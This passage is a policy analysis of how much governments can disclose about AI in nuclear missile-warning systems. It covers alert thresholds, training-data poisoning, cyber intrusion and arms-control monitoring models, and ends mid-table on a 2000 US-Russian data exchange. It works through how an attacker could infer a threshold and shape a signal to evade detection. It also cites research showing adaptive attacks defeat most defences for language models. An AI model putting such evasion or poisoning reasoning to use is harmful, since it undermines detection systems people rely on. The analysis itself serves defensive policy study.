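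Suppose the government announces the 0.13% figure to reassure its rival. If the rival knows the shape of the noise, it can work out that the threshold is 3, and that a signal centred on 1.72 has a 90% chance of going undetected in any one look. Had the government announced 2.3%, the rival would have had to weaken its signal to 0.72 to have the same chance. The rival can therefore use a stronger signal when the announced figure is more reassuring.

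A real attacker would face several obstacles. A satellite that scans every 10 seconds gets six looks in a minute. If the looks are independent, a signal centred on 1.72 has only a 53% chance of escaping all six. If ten such missiles fly at once, and their chances are also independent, the chance that all ten escape is about 0.2%. So in this example a faint signal is more useful for a small strike, perhaps against a radar or a command centre, than for a massive one. But the 0.2% figure would be much too low if all ten missiles exploited the same blind spot in the model, because a model that misreads one missile of a new type will probably misread the other nine.

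The attacker must also convert the score into something physical, such as engine heat. If an ordinary missile scores 3 on average, a signal of 1.72 is about 57% as strong. On a better sensor, where an ordinary missile scores 5, the attacker would have to reduce the signal to about a third. A government that publishes its false-alarm rate but not its sensors' sensitivity therefore reveals less, although rivals may be able to estimate the sensitivity from physics, as Forden and colleagues did with other features of Russian satellites.

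Rounding the figure helps somewhat. If the government said only that false alarms occur in fewer than one look in 20, the rival would learn that the threshold is at least 1.64. It could be sure that a signal centred on 0.36 has at least a 90% chance of going undetected in one look, but it couldn't be sure of those odds for a stronger signal. The Space Force's published ratio of 1,200 false alarms to each real event is even harder to exploit, because the rival would also need to know the number of looks and the shape of the noise.

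### False and corrupted data

An attacker could also try to make the system produce false results. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) warn in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a study for the US State Department, that adversaries might falsify the datasets behind a model or break into the data flows that feed it. Corrupted training examples could cause lasting errors, while false data during a crisis could cause errors when they are most dangerous. Information from the models and data layer would help an attacker plan either. For example, a list of the archives used to train a model might convince a rival that the developers were careful, but it would also show an attacker which archives to corrupt.

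An attacker might want the system to miss an attack or to report one that is not happening. It could also gain if leaders only suspected that their data were corrupt, because they might then hesitate over a genuine warning. Wehsener and colleagues identified this "liar's dividend" as a cause of paralysis or unintended escalation. This risk is a reason to be careful about publicising weaknesses, even those that would be hard to exploit.

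How much harm false data could do depends on how much people trust the machine. In a tabletop exercise run by Wehsener and colleagues, players gave less weight to information from AI tools than to information from people. Podvig worries about too much trust in the American warning system. He thinks its reputation for reliability might keep operators from questioning a false but credible alarm, so the chance of a mistaken launch could be higher than in Russia even if false alarms are rarer. A rival would be reassured to learn that American operators doubt their software and check it. Learning that operators rarely overrule the software would give a rival reason to worry and an attacker reason to focus on it.

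### Network weaknesses that nobody can reveal

Military networks are vulnerable even without an internet connection. Wehsener and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges although their control systems were isolated, and the 2020 SolarWinds intrusion, in which attackers reached many organisations through a software supplier. They think it is probably best to assume that someone has already broken in. Many older American nuclear systems are analog, so replacing them with software will bring new weaknesses.

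A description of how a government tests and updates its software would reassure a rival that nobody can install a faulty program unnoticed. But it could identify the contractors and approval steps that an intruder would need to get past. The risk rises with the level of detail. A statement that an independent office reviews every update is much less useful to an intruder than the office's name, schedule and tools.

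*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), by the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, explains why a state can threaten a rival with its missiles but not with hidden cyber access to the rival's nuclear command system. The state can show its missiles and still have them afterwards, but if it reveals the access, the rival will close it off.

Gartzke and Lindsay think that a secret ability to disable an opponent's nuclear forces could make war more likely. Suppose that state A has secretly found a way to stop state B's launch orders. State A believes that it can win a confrontation, and state B believes that its forces will work, so each has a reason to stand firm. If state A revealed the weakness, state B would be more likely to back down, or would repair the fault and restore the balance. State A has a strong reason to keep the weakness secret, because a repair would end its advantage.

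According to an analysis NSI (2021) published for US Strategic Command, one of the first risks each side will consider taking in a crisis is a cyber or anti-satellite attack on the other's command and control.

Disclosure cannot solve this problem, because a government cannot disclose an intrusion it has not detected. It also has no reason to publicise a known weakness before repairing it. Repaired faults are safer to discuss. Forden and colleagues note that the Soviet Union apparently began using a second satellite position in 1984, the year after sunlight caused a false alarm in its satellites, so that at least one satellite would always have a view free of reflections. Explaining the fault after that would have helped an attacker much less than explaining it in 1983.

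### Timing an attack

An attack is too fast to assess in time if its warheads land before the other side has confirmed the attack and sent its orders. Podvig calculated that in most scenarios the United States would have confirmation from both satellites and radars about 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might detect nothing until about 20 minutes before impact, and might not have confirmation from both kinds of sensor until 15 to 17 minutes before, or even 10. Russia has less time mainly because American submarines can launch from much closer and Russian radars are nearer to the targets they protect. Postol estimated in 2022 slides that Russian leaders would have only seven or eight minutes of radar warning of an attack by submarine-launched missiles.

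Outsiders can calculate these figures from maps, missile speeds and radar horizons, but not how long the people and software take. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that confirmation arrives 10 minutes before impact. If the conference, the leader's decision and the transmission of the order take 12 minutes in total, an attacker that knows this can expect its warheads to land before the order gets through. If they take seven minutes, it must expect retaliation.

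A state with a fast decision process might gain from disclosing it, while a state with a slow one would reveal a serious weakness. AI is a particularly sensitive subject because governments often justify it by the minutes it would save. A claim that software has halved assessment time might discourage an attacker, but it might also alarm a rival that was hoping for slow and careful decisions.

Podvig supports secrecy as a way to prevent accidental launches. He suggests that the United States and Russia should keep their missiles off alert most of the time and not reveal when. An attacker could then never know when to strike, because the other side's missiles might be ready on any day. If both sides could verify each other's status, they might race to put their forces back on alert in a crisis. He accepts that his proposal would do nothing to build trust, but argues that a missile off alert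 is safe from accidental launch whether or not the other side knows.

### Striking the sensors

On 22 or 23 May 2024, a Ukrainian drone damaged the Armavir radar station in southern Russia, which has two Voronezh-DM radars with a range of some 6,000 kilometres (RFE/RL, *Satellite Photos Show Ukrainian Drone Strike Damaged Russian Radar Station*, 2024). On 26 May another drone attacked a radar at Orsk, reportedly 1,800 kilometres from its launch site (Kyiv Independent, 2024). The radars were part of Russia's strategic early warning system (Acton, *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, 2024). The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* called the Armavir attack apparently the first of its kind.

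Ukraine's motive is unclear. The War Zone suggested that the Armavir radar could track US-made long-range ATACMS missiles. But in a Washington Post report quoted in Espreso's *US concerned about Ukraine's strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations* (2024), an unnamed US official said that the sites had not supported Russia's war in Ukraine. The official feared that Moscow might think its nuclear deterrent was being targeted.

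Ukraine could find two enormous buildings without any Russian disclosure, but satellite photographs of the debris could not show how much warning capability Russia had lost or whether other sensors covered the gap. If Russia had explained that its other sensors still covered the area, the United States would have had less reason to fear a panicked Russian reaction. Ukraine would also have learned how much its strikes had achieved and whether more were worthwhile.

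In a similar case in the Gulf, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed on 28 February 2026 to have destroyed an American-made early-warning radar in Qatar that was worth about $1.1 billion, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran claims it destroyed US missile tracking radar in Qatar* (2026). The Guards said they had hit it with a missile, but Ynet reported assessments that the weapon was probably a drone. Six weeks later, The Aviationist (2026) judged that new images were consistent with damage to part of the installation, but did not show the full extent of the damage or whether the radar still worked. Again, the attacker knew where the radar was, but outsiders could not tell how much warning its owner had lost.

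### Warning systems that also serve conventional war

Warning sensors are more likely to be attacked if they also help with conventional fighting. Analysts call this mixing of nuclear and conventional systems entanglement. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) describes how it could lead to nuclear war by mistake. One side attacks a radar or satellite because it is helping the enemy shoot down conventional missiles. This "incidental attack", as Acton calls it, also weakens the enemy's nuclear warning, and the enemy may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming.

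New weapons can make a sensor useful in a conventional war for the first time. Ground radars would barely detect long-range boost-glide weapons, which are launched by rocket and then glide to their targets. Early-warning satellites would probably be the best existing means of detecting their launch. If the United States deployed conventional versions, Russian satellites previously used only for nuclear warning would become useful in a conventional war, giving Washington a reason to attack them. Longer-range conventional ballistic missiles would likewise make ground radars useful in a conventional war. In 2019 Acton thought only one American early-warning radar of this type, at Fylingdales in Britain, was likely to play a significant part in defending against conventional ballistic missiles.

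Better software can increase the risk in the same way. Acton warned that improvements in early-warning technology would make incidental attacks more likely if they let radars and satellites contribute more to conventional operations. The Defense Innovation Unit's planned fusion software could have this effect if it drew on nuclear warning sensors, because an enemy in a conventional war gains more by destroying a sensor that contributes more to a shared picture.

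The consequences are worse when a warning system has few backups. Acton found that cost-cutting after the Cold War had reduced the backups in the American system. According to an undated War on the Rocks article, the United States would rely on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack once it had retired its older ones. Acton believes China may be considering launching its missiles once it detects an attack. If so, damage to its sensors in a conventional war could make its leaders fear that they must use their nuclear forces or lose them.

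Disclosing which sensors and software serve both nuclear and conventional purposes would help an enemy choose its targets. But it could also protect those systems, because an attacker may hold back if it understands that a radar is part of the nuclear warning system. Acton favours raising awareness of the danger of such attacks, including through public statements. He thinks the United States went too far in 2018, when it said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack on its nuclear command systems, and that rivals might dismiss the threat as a bluff. A warning works best for a sensor with no conventional role. If the radar is also guiding defences against the attacker's missiles, the attacker still has a reason to hit it.

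### Command sites and the people in them

Command sites raise similar problems, especially in smaller nuclear states. Saltini and colleagues report that India and Pakistan concentrate their command hubs near their political centres and have less infrastructure than the larger powers. Analysts worry that one strike could disable such a system. A detailed account of how the human checkpoints in those states connect could show an attacker which site to hit.

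An attacker could also target staff. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Their report, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, describes how commercial data can expose people who work for nuclear organisations. A smartphone can exchange as many as 200 data fields with a mobile phone mast, and data brokers may sell the information. Adversaries could combine it with other data to identify staff and then harass, deceive or blackmail them. A state can reassure a rival by disclosing that an officer reviews every doubtful track, without giving the officer's unit, workplace or shift, details that would be much more dangerous to reveal.

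### How much does secrecy protect?

Much of what governments keep secret about warning systems is already visible. Commercial satellites photograph the radars, amateurs and governments track the satellites, and anyone with a map can calculate flight times. The gaps in Russia's warning coverage became public knowledge through physics and open records. In June 2025 Ukraine struck five Russian airbases with drones launched from civilian trucks parked nearby, and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. Knowing the bombers' locations was enough to target them.

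Security engineers have a more general objection to secrecy. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Designs leak through spies, defectors and captured equipment. An army can change a lost key by the next day, but it may have to start again if it relied on keeping the design secret. Engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle widely, and by that standard a government that would be in danger if a rival learned how its warning software works is already in danger, because it cannot be sure that the rival does not know.

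The principle fits some parts of a warning system better than others. An alert threshold is a little like a key, because operators can change it if they think a rival has learned it. A gap in radar coverage is harder to fix, and Russia could not have closed its Pacific gap overnight. Engineers who follow the principle design for the day when their secrets leak, but they do not have to publish anything. Cryptographers publish their designs so that outside experts can find mistakes. But few outsiders could test a nuclear warning system properly, and those with the best equipment to do so work for rival governments.

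Learned models have no small key that developers can change. A model's knowledge and errors are spread across its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Developers can retrain it, but a new model trained on similar examples will often make similar mistakes. Researchers have known for more than a decade that an input made to fool one image classifier often fools another.

Recent research on language models shows how much an attacker gains by adapting to a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against inputs that make such models misbehave. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers put much more effort into attacks designed around each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of the 12. Those defences had looked strong largely because nobody had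 tailored attacks to their design, the mistake Kerckhoffs warned against.

These results do not transfer directly to nuclear warning. Someone attacking a language model can try thousands of inputs and see the outputs. A state cannot fire thousands of missiles to find out which ones its rival's software misses, and it does not see how the software classifies the few it fires in tests. It must also get past a second kind of sensor, unless the system merges data from both kinds into a single result. But a state that obtained a copy of the model could run the experiments in private, as often as it liked, and learn things it could never learn from missile tests. The weights and training data are therefore the parts of the architecture with the strongest case for secrecy. A rival does not need to see them to judge whether people check the software's results.

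## When does the tradeoff rule out an agreement?

Two rivals may both want to limit how they use AI in nuclear warning and still fail to agree. Each would want to check that the other was keeping its promise, and the checks could reveal blind spots, alert thresholds or model weights. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains when this problem rules out an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals rarely agree to limit their arms. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals who agreed to arm less could keep the same balance of power and save much of that money. They argue that fear of secret cheating only partly explains this, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in. They try to explain why states refuse inspections.

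### A floor and a ceiling for monitoring

In their model, one state might arm and the other might monitor it. The two bargain over their disputes in repeated rounds. In each round the monitoring state either makes a peaceful offer or takes a costly action, such as sanctions, air strikes, an invasion or a build-up of its own. If it makes an offer, the arming state decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept. It can then secretly invest in new weapons, which costs money and may fail. Before the next round the monitoring state receives a signal that may reveal the investment.

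Letting monitors in raises the chance that they catch secret arming. It can also help the monitoring state win a war or an arms race, because inspectors may recruit spies or identify targets.

In a deal, the arming state promises not to arm and receives better terms in return. It will keep its promise only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring catches a round of secret arming, λ is the chance that the round produces the new weapon, and k is its cost. W is what the arming state could expect once it had the weapon, and V is what it would get if the deal collapsed. S is the total value that both states gain by avoiding an arms race or a war, and δ, a number below 1, discounts future payoffs. The left side is what a state stands to lose by cheating. The other state can withdraw its reward only if it discovers the cheating, either because the weapon appears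 or because monitoring catches a failed attempt. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost.

Solving for τ gives the least monitoring that deters cheating. This minimum is higher if a state could arm quickly, or if a few new weapons would matter a great deal. An agreement to hold 100 nuclear weapons therefore needs less monitoring than an agreement to hold none.

Openness also has an upper limit, beyond which the monitoring state would learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the deal. The other state foresees this and refuses access. Coe and Vaynman place the limit at the point where the two states' best ways of breaking the deal are together worth as much as the deal itself.

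No deal is possible if the monitoring state's own satellites and spies cannot provide the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, and that minimum is more than the inspected state can safely accept. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no upper limit on the monitoring it could safely accept, and some level of monitoring would support a deal however tempting it was to cheat.

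An appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* shows that a state without a deal refuses monitoring even when its rival already knows it is arming, because openness would only weaken it in a conflict. Russian or Chinese silence about AI in warning systems is therefore weak evidence that either country has something alarming to hide. The appendix also shows that when both states arm and inspect each other, a severe tradeoff for one of them is enough to prevent a deal. The United States has already published far more about its warning systems than Russia or China has, so mutual inspection would probably harm their security more. The Cold War had a similar imbalance, and the United States usually demanded inspections while the Soviet Union usually refused them.

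The model makes agreement easier by assuming that monitors never mistake compliance for cheating. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest chance of such mistakes would not change their results much, but a larger one would make deals harder to sustain. Software inspectors could easily make such mistakes, for example by assuming that a test mode that runs without an operator is how the system normally works.

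### An illustration with invented numbers

A much simpler version shows the same conflict. Let q be the chance that monitoring catches a violation, g the gain from undetected cheating and p the penalty if caught. Cheating has an expected value of (1 − q)g − qp, which is zero or less when q is at least g/(g + p). Let b be the inspected state's benefit from the deal and s the security it loses per unit of q. The state accepts monitoring only if sq ≤ b, so q can be at most b/s.

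With g = 2, p = 3 and b = 1, the outcome depends on s:

| Security lost per unit of monitoring (s) | Least monitoring that deters cheating | Most monitoring the inspected state accepts | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Yes, with q between 0.4 and 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | No |

If the other values stay the same, no agreement is possible once s exceeds 2.5. At s = 4, other changes could still make one possible. A penalty of 6 would lower the floor to 0.25, equal to the ceiling. If the monitoring state's own satellites already detected a fifth of violations, inspectors would have to add only 0.2 to the probability of detection. The resulting loss would be 0.8, less than the benefit of 1.

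The gain from cheating matters as much as the harm from inspection. If two states promise not to do something neither much wants to do, g might be only 0.2. The floor then drops to about 0.06, and a deal is possible even at s = 4 if it is worth at least 0.25 to the inspected state. A ban on launching nuclear weapons without a human order may be such a promise for states confident they could retaliate after an attack. For a state with the fears that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, g is larger.

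### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms competitions, which together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had abandoned its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not establish this from outside the country. Thorough inspections would have needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which protected him as well as concealing weapons programmes. The United States was also helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to these sites. American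 leaders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

This case supports the theory's account of motive well, because captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger inspections posed to the regime. It gives less support to Coe and Vaynman's claim that there would have been no war without the tradeoff. They point out that American investigators satisfied themselves after the invasion, but by then Saddam's government had fallen. If Washington wanted him gone for other reasons, it might have rejected any inspection result.

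Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so countries could check compliance from spies and newspapers, without inspectors. Armies could expand quickly by calling up conscripts, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspections could have detected either change, as Allied supervision of Germany had shown, but Britain refused them. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know.

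The contrast between ships and aircraft fits the theory well, but Britain's reason for refusing fits it less well. In the model, the harm comes from a rival that exploits what it learns, whereas ministers worried that France, a partner, would see "the bareness of the cupboard" and stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A government that discloses weaknesses in its nuclear warning might also have to worry about losing the confidence of allies that depend on its protection.

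Coe and Vaynman compare failed and successful Cold War talks on similar weapons. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers at existing levels, with inspections, and Moscow refused. In 1972 the two governments concluded SALT I without inspectors, because they could now count missile silos by satellite. The agreement limited launchers, which were visible to satellites, but did not count the missiles inside them.

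That change has more than one explanation. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, which was reason enough to refuse. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) later gave a different explanation in *Dual Use Deception*. They argue that military missiles had moved into silos by the late 1960s, while rockets for space exploration still used large, well-known launch sites, so American analysts could tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe think better satellites had little to do with this.

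The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the best evidence that a severe tradeoff can become mild. It banned a class of land-based missiles that could move at night and escape satellites, so the United States and the Soviet Union needed inspectors to verify the ban. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused, and American officials later realised they could not accept such inspections at their own sites either. The two sides settled on continuous monitoring at one production site each, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing details of permitted ones.

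But Soviet politics had also changed. According to memoirs and Politburo records, Mikhail Gorbachev's circle decided that the generals were mostly hiding disorganisation. The chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors would "see all that shame", but the political leaders overruled him. In the illustration, either s had fallen or Gorbachev valued the deal more, which would raise b. We can't easily tell which happened from the outcome, because Coe and Vaynman measure the tradeoff by what leaders believed, and leaders who want an agreement have a motive to believe that inspections are safe.

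### Which technologies are hardest to limit

Vaynman and Volpe ask why some technologies cause more trouble than others. They scored 24 military technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, on two features. Some technologies changed over time, so there are 29 cases. The first feature is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors must look closely. The second is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is widely used, an inspector who examines it may also learn about much else.

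| | Few uses | Used in many systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles (2 cases, such as long-range missiles since 1970) | Inspections risky but often unnecessary (16 cases, such as warships) |
| **Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart** | Close inspection necessary but tolerable (6 cases, such as nuclear technology) | Close inspection necessary and too revealing (5 cases, such as drones and cyber weapons) |

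Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right combination the "dead zone". Governments reached only one agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has serious verification problems.

Satellites entered the dead zone in the 1970s, when armed forces and businesses both came to depend on them and the same spacecraft could repair or sabotage a satellite. Limits on anti-satellite weapons could have protected warning satellites, and American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on them. Moscow wanted the limits to cover the US Space Shuttle, and Washington refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed by inspections could "create an unacceptable risk".

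By contrast, many states accepted inspections of civilian nuclear plants, although those plants can also make material for bombs. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they did not mention any wider military danger.

The dead zone contains only five cases, so the pattern is suggestive at best. One of the five is motor vehicles, and the reasons few governments would have wanted to restrict them have little to do with inspection.

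### Applying the two tests to warning software

Vaynman and Volpe did not study warning software. They left out components and support technologies such as communications, partly because states have little to gain from limiting them. Applying their tests to warning software extends their work. The lack of any agreement on such software could also mean that no government has wanted one.

The first test needs adapting because everything in a missile-warning centre is military. Here the test is whether an observer can tell a permitted use from a forbidden one. Suppose two states agree that a person must confirm every alert before it goes any further. Vaynman and Volpe look for differences in physical appearance, development, deployment and the time it takes to convert one use into another. A program that waits for confirmation looks the same as one that does not. Developers may have built both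 in the same way, on the same computers, and an operator could switch from one to the other by changing a setting. The Defense Innovation Unit's planned fusion software is meant to work either way. Inspectors who saw an analyst confirming alerts one day would not know whether the software waited for confirmation the next.

Warning software also does badly on the second test, because most American nuclear command systems have conventional missions too. To check how the planned fusion software handles alerts, inspectors might have to see which intelligence feeds it combines and how much weight it gives to each.

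By Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning, software with narrower uses, such as a program that only composes launch messages, should be easier to inspect. But their measure mostly reflects the number of secrets an inspection might expose rather than the value of each. Inspectors at a West German reactor could learn little about the country's defences, whereas inspectors of a launch-message system would be examining the means a nuclear state uses to retaliate.

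Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to limit military AI to fail for these reasons, and suggest that governments regulate behaviour that others can observe instead. They concede that a victim could then respond only after the damage was done. That is far too late for an unauthorised nuclear launch, but regulating observable behaviour is more workable for lesser actions, such as sending bomber crews to their aircraft because of an unconfirmed alarm, as happened in 1980.

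### Other reasons why states fail to agree

Talks may fail before anyone discusses monitoring. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, the political scientist Weisiger (2024) argues that today's leaders do not see the lack of agreements as dangerous enough. It took the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to persuade their predecessors, and he doubts that the false alarms of the Cold War made governments much more willing to negotiate. If he is right, the near misses of 1979 to 1983 may not motivate talks about AI either.

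Weisiger also describes a bargaining problem in which a government that seems eager for arms control invites its rival to demand something in return, such as concessions over Ukraine. He suggests that China may leave an American hotline call unanswered to signal resolve, because Washington cares about the line. He also finds it hard to imagine an American president reaching an agreement that no significant faction in Congress would oppose.

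In response to the argument from domestic politics, Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks and doves in Washington mostly disagreed about how much monitoring was enough, and that if monitoring were harmless, everyone could have accepted the amount the hawks wanted. This reasoning applies to sceptics who sincerely doubt that they would catch cheating, but not to politicians who oppose any concession to a rival or want to keep an advantage that the agreement would remove.

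Distrust explains the absence of an agreement less well than it seems to. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out that arms control usually takes place between adversaries, who need to believe only that the other side also benefits. The Soviet Union broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, but it and the United States still signed the INF Treaty in 1987, two years before they resolved the violation. Distrust does lead states to demand more monitoring, which makes a severe tradeoff worse.

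If monitoring is the main obstacle, a less revealing way to check compliance should revive stalled talks, but it should make no difference if one side is holding out for an advantage. In the INF talks, a narrower inspection plan came before agreement. This supports the monitoring explanation, though the arrival of new Soviet leaders may also help explain the agreement.

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when political upheaval in one state leaves its rivals unsure whether it still wants to cheat. A government that is confident its rival will cheat won't sign anything, but if upheaval makes it less certain, it may risk an agreement with intensive monitoring. For example, in 1987 Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, while Soviet officials studied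 Reagan's falling popularity.

Vaynman's argument complements the tradeoff, because Vaynman treats the security risk of monitoring as one reason states hesitate. Upheaval can also end agreements, as political change in Germany and Japan ended the interwar naval limits.

### Exchanging information without limiting anything

An agreement to limit AI creates a rule that someone could break, so each side needs enough transparency to catch violations. If two governments only agree to tell each other how they test their warning software, neither has promised to give up anything, so the illustration no longer requires a minimum level of transparency. Each state only has to decide, for each fact, whether it gains more than it loses by sharing it. At s = 4, a state would reject a treaty that needs q = 0.4, because it would lose 1.6 to gain 1. It might still share a fact if doing so loses it 0.2 and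 a calmer rival is worth 0.3.

Coe and Vaynman assume that a state already reveals any information it benefits from revealing, with or without an agreement. If so, an exchange can add only facts that a government would not volunteer alone but would trade for similar facts from its rival. They also warn that a rival can use voluntary reports to work out things the reporting state did not mean to reveal, as a published false-alarm rate can reveal a threshold.

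The recipient still has to decide whether to believe a statement, since a government with unsafe software has an incentive to call it safe. Some statements are easy to check. If a state announces a missile test for Tuesday, others can see whether a missile flies. They cannot similarly observe whether an officer reviews every doubtful track. But a state that receives a false statement is in less danger than one whose treaty partner cheats, because it has not given up any weapons or software in return. It can therefore accept weaker proof and treat the statement as one piece of evidence among many.

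According to Vaynman, states that agree to only light exchanges of information have usually cooperated informally and then become less sure of each other. Rivals that already expected cheating tend to demand intensive monitoring or sign nothing. If that pattern holds, governments would more easily agree to a light exchange about warning software when they already believe their rivals want to avoid a mistaken launch.

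## What happened when nuclear rivals shared warning and command information?

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have tried limited exchanges of warning and command information since the 1960s. Diplomats call these confidence-building measures, voluntary steps such as notifications or hotlines that make rivals less likely to misread each other but don't limit their forces. The simplest have lasted for decades, but the two most ambitious never began operating. Nearly all dealt with events, such as a missile launch, or with safety devices. None showed either side how the other judges whether a warning is real, which is where AI would matter most.

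### Locks on nuclear weapons

By the early 1960s the United States had stationed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe. Allied aircraft and missiles would have carried many of them in a war, and American officials worried that somebody might use one without the President's order. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. These are locks that stop a weapon from working until someone enters the right code.

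The administration chose to discuss the locks publicly, and in December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, spoke about them at an arms control symposium in Michigan. American officials hoped the news would reassure the Soviet Union and encourage it to install similar devices.

This openness did little harm because the locks followed Kerckhoffs's principle. A Soviet agent who knew that an American warhead had a lock still needed the code, which the United States could change. Soviet planners did learn one useful fact, that forces in Europe could not fire if an attack cut them off from whoever held the codes. But they would probably have guessed that a President wanted to control his own weapons.

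The Soviet Union later fitted locks to its own nuclear weapons. This is hard to attribute to American openness, because Soviet leaders had their own strong reasons to stop officers from acting alone.

Disclosing that a lock exists also does not show how people use it. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer who publicised Perimeter, wrote in 2004 that while he served in the 1970s, the Air Force had set the codes for a similar lock on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. He believed commanders feared that real codes would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code to launch or enable a missile. Soviet officials could not have determined which account was right from anything Washington published about the locks.

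### Notices of accidents and launches

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which took effect the same day. According to a negotiating history posted by the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement grew out of the SALT arms talks, where one working group dealt with exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another with improving the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

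Under the agreement, each side must tell the other immediately about an accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. It must also report unidentified objects that its missile-warning systems detect, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create a risk of nuclear war. Finally, it must give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its territory towards the other side.

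These duties were a poor fit for the false alarm of November 1979, which came from test software, not from a sensor detecting an unidentified object. Another article allows either side to volunteer or request information about unexplained nuclear incidents, but does not require it to. The same problem would arise if a machine-learning system mistook noise for a missile, because the agreement covers things that sensors detect and barely addresses errors in interpreting them.

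The next agreement was narrower and worked better. On 31 May 1988 the two governments agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. The governments send it through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, communication offices in the two capitals that they agreed to create in September 1987.

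The launch notification terms let governments protect secrets by keeping some details vague. For a submarine launch, a government need only name a sea or bay, or a quarter of an ocean, which is far too large an area to help anyone hunting the submarine. The notice stays valid for four days, so the other side does not learn the exact time. The launching state also decides how large an impact area to declare.

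When Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty in 2023, it said it would continue to notify the United States of ballistic missile launches under their 1988 agreement. That agreement may have outlived many others because a state gives away little by announcing a test that its rival would probably detect anyway.

### A shared room in Colorado

In September 1998, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share what their warning systems detected. *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* (Steinbruner, 2001) describes a hurried announcement by two weakened leaders, with Clinton facing impeachment and Yeltsin in poor health. The agreement nonetheless addressed a serious problem. The United States could assure Russia that it would not mistakenly detect an attack, but Russia could not offer a comparable assurance because its warning system was decaying.

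Russia suspended the talks in spring 1999 to protest NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The idea revived because people feared that computers storing only the last two digits of a year would fail on 1 January 2000. Some speculated that warning systems might break down or missiles might launch by themselves.

From 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000, eighteen Russian officers worked beside American ones at a temporary centre at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado. They worked near Cheyenne Mountain, which housed the main American warning centre, but not inside it. Steinbruner reports that both sides found the experience pleasant. No major problem occurred, so the officers never had to resolve a serious alarm together.

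The conditions were unusually favourable. Both sides feared a computer fault unrelated to either side's intentions, and the arrangement lasted less than a month. It was also on American soil, so the question of whether Russia could tax American equipment did not arise.

### What the Joint Data Exchange Center would have passed on

On 4 June 2000, Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement for a permanent version in Moscow. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) and its appendices describe a Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) with 16 Americans and 81 Russians, 62 of whom would have been security and support staff. Each side would have supplied two officers for every shift.

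The exchange was to grow in three phases. In the first, Russia and the United States would each report any launches they detected of either country's intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles and, with rare exceptions, space rockets. The second would add their other ballistic missiles that could travel more than 1,500 kilometres or climb above 500 kilometres. The third would add other countries' missiles that might cross or land on Russian or American territory.

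For each launch, the officers would have received the following data.

| Item | Form | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
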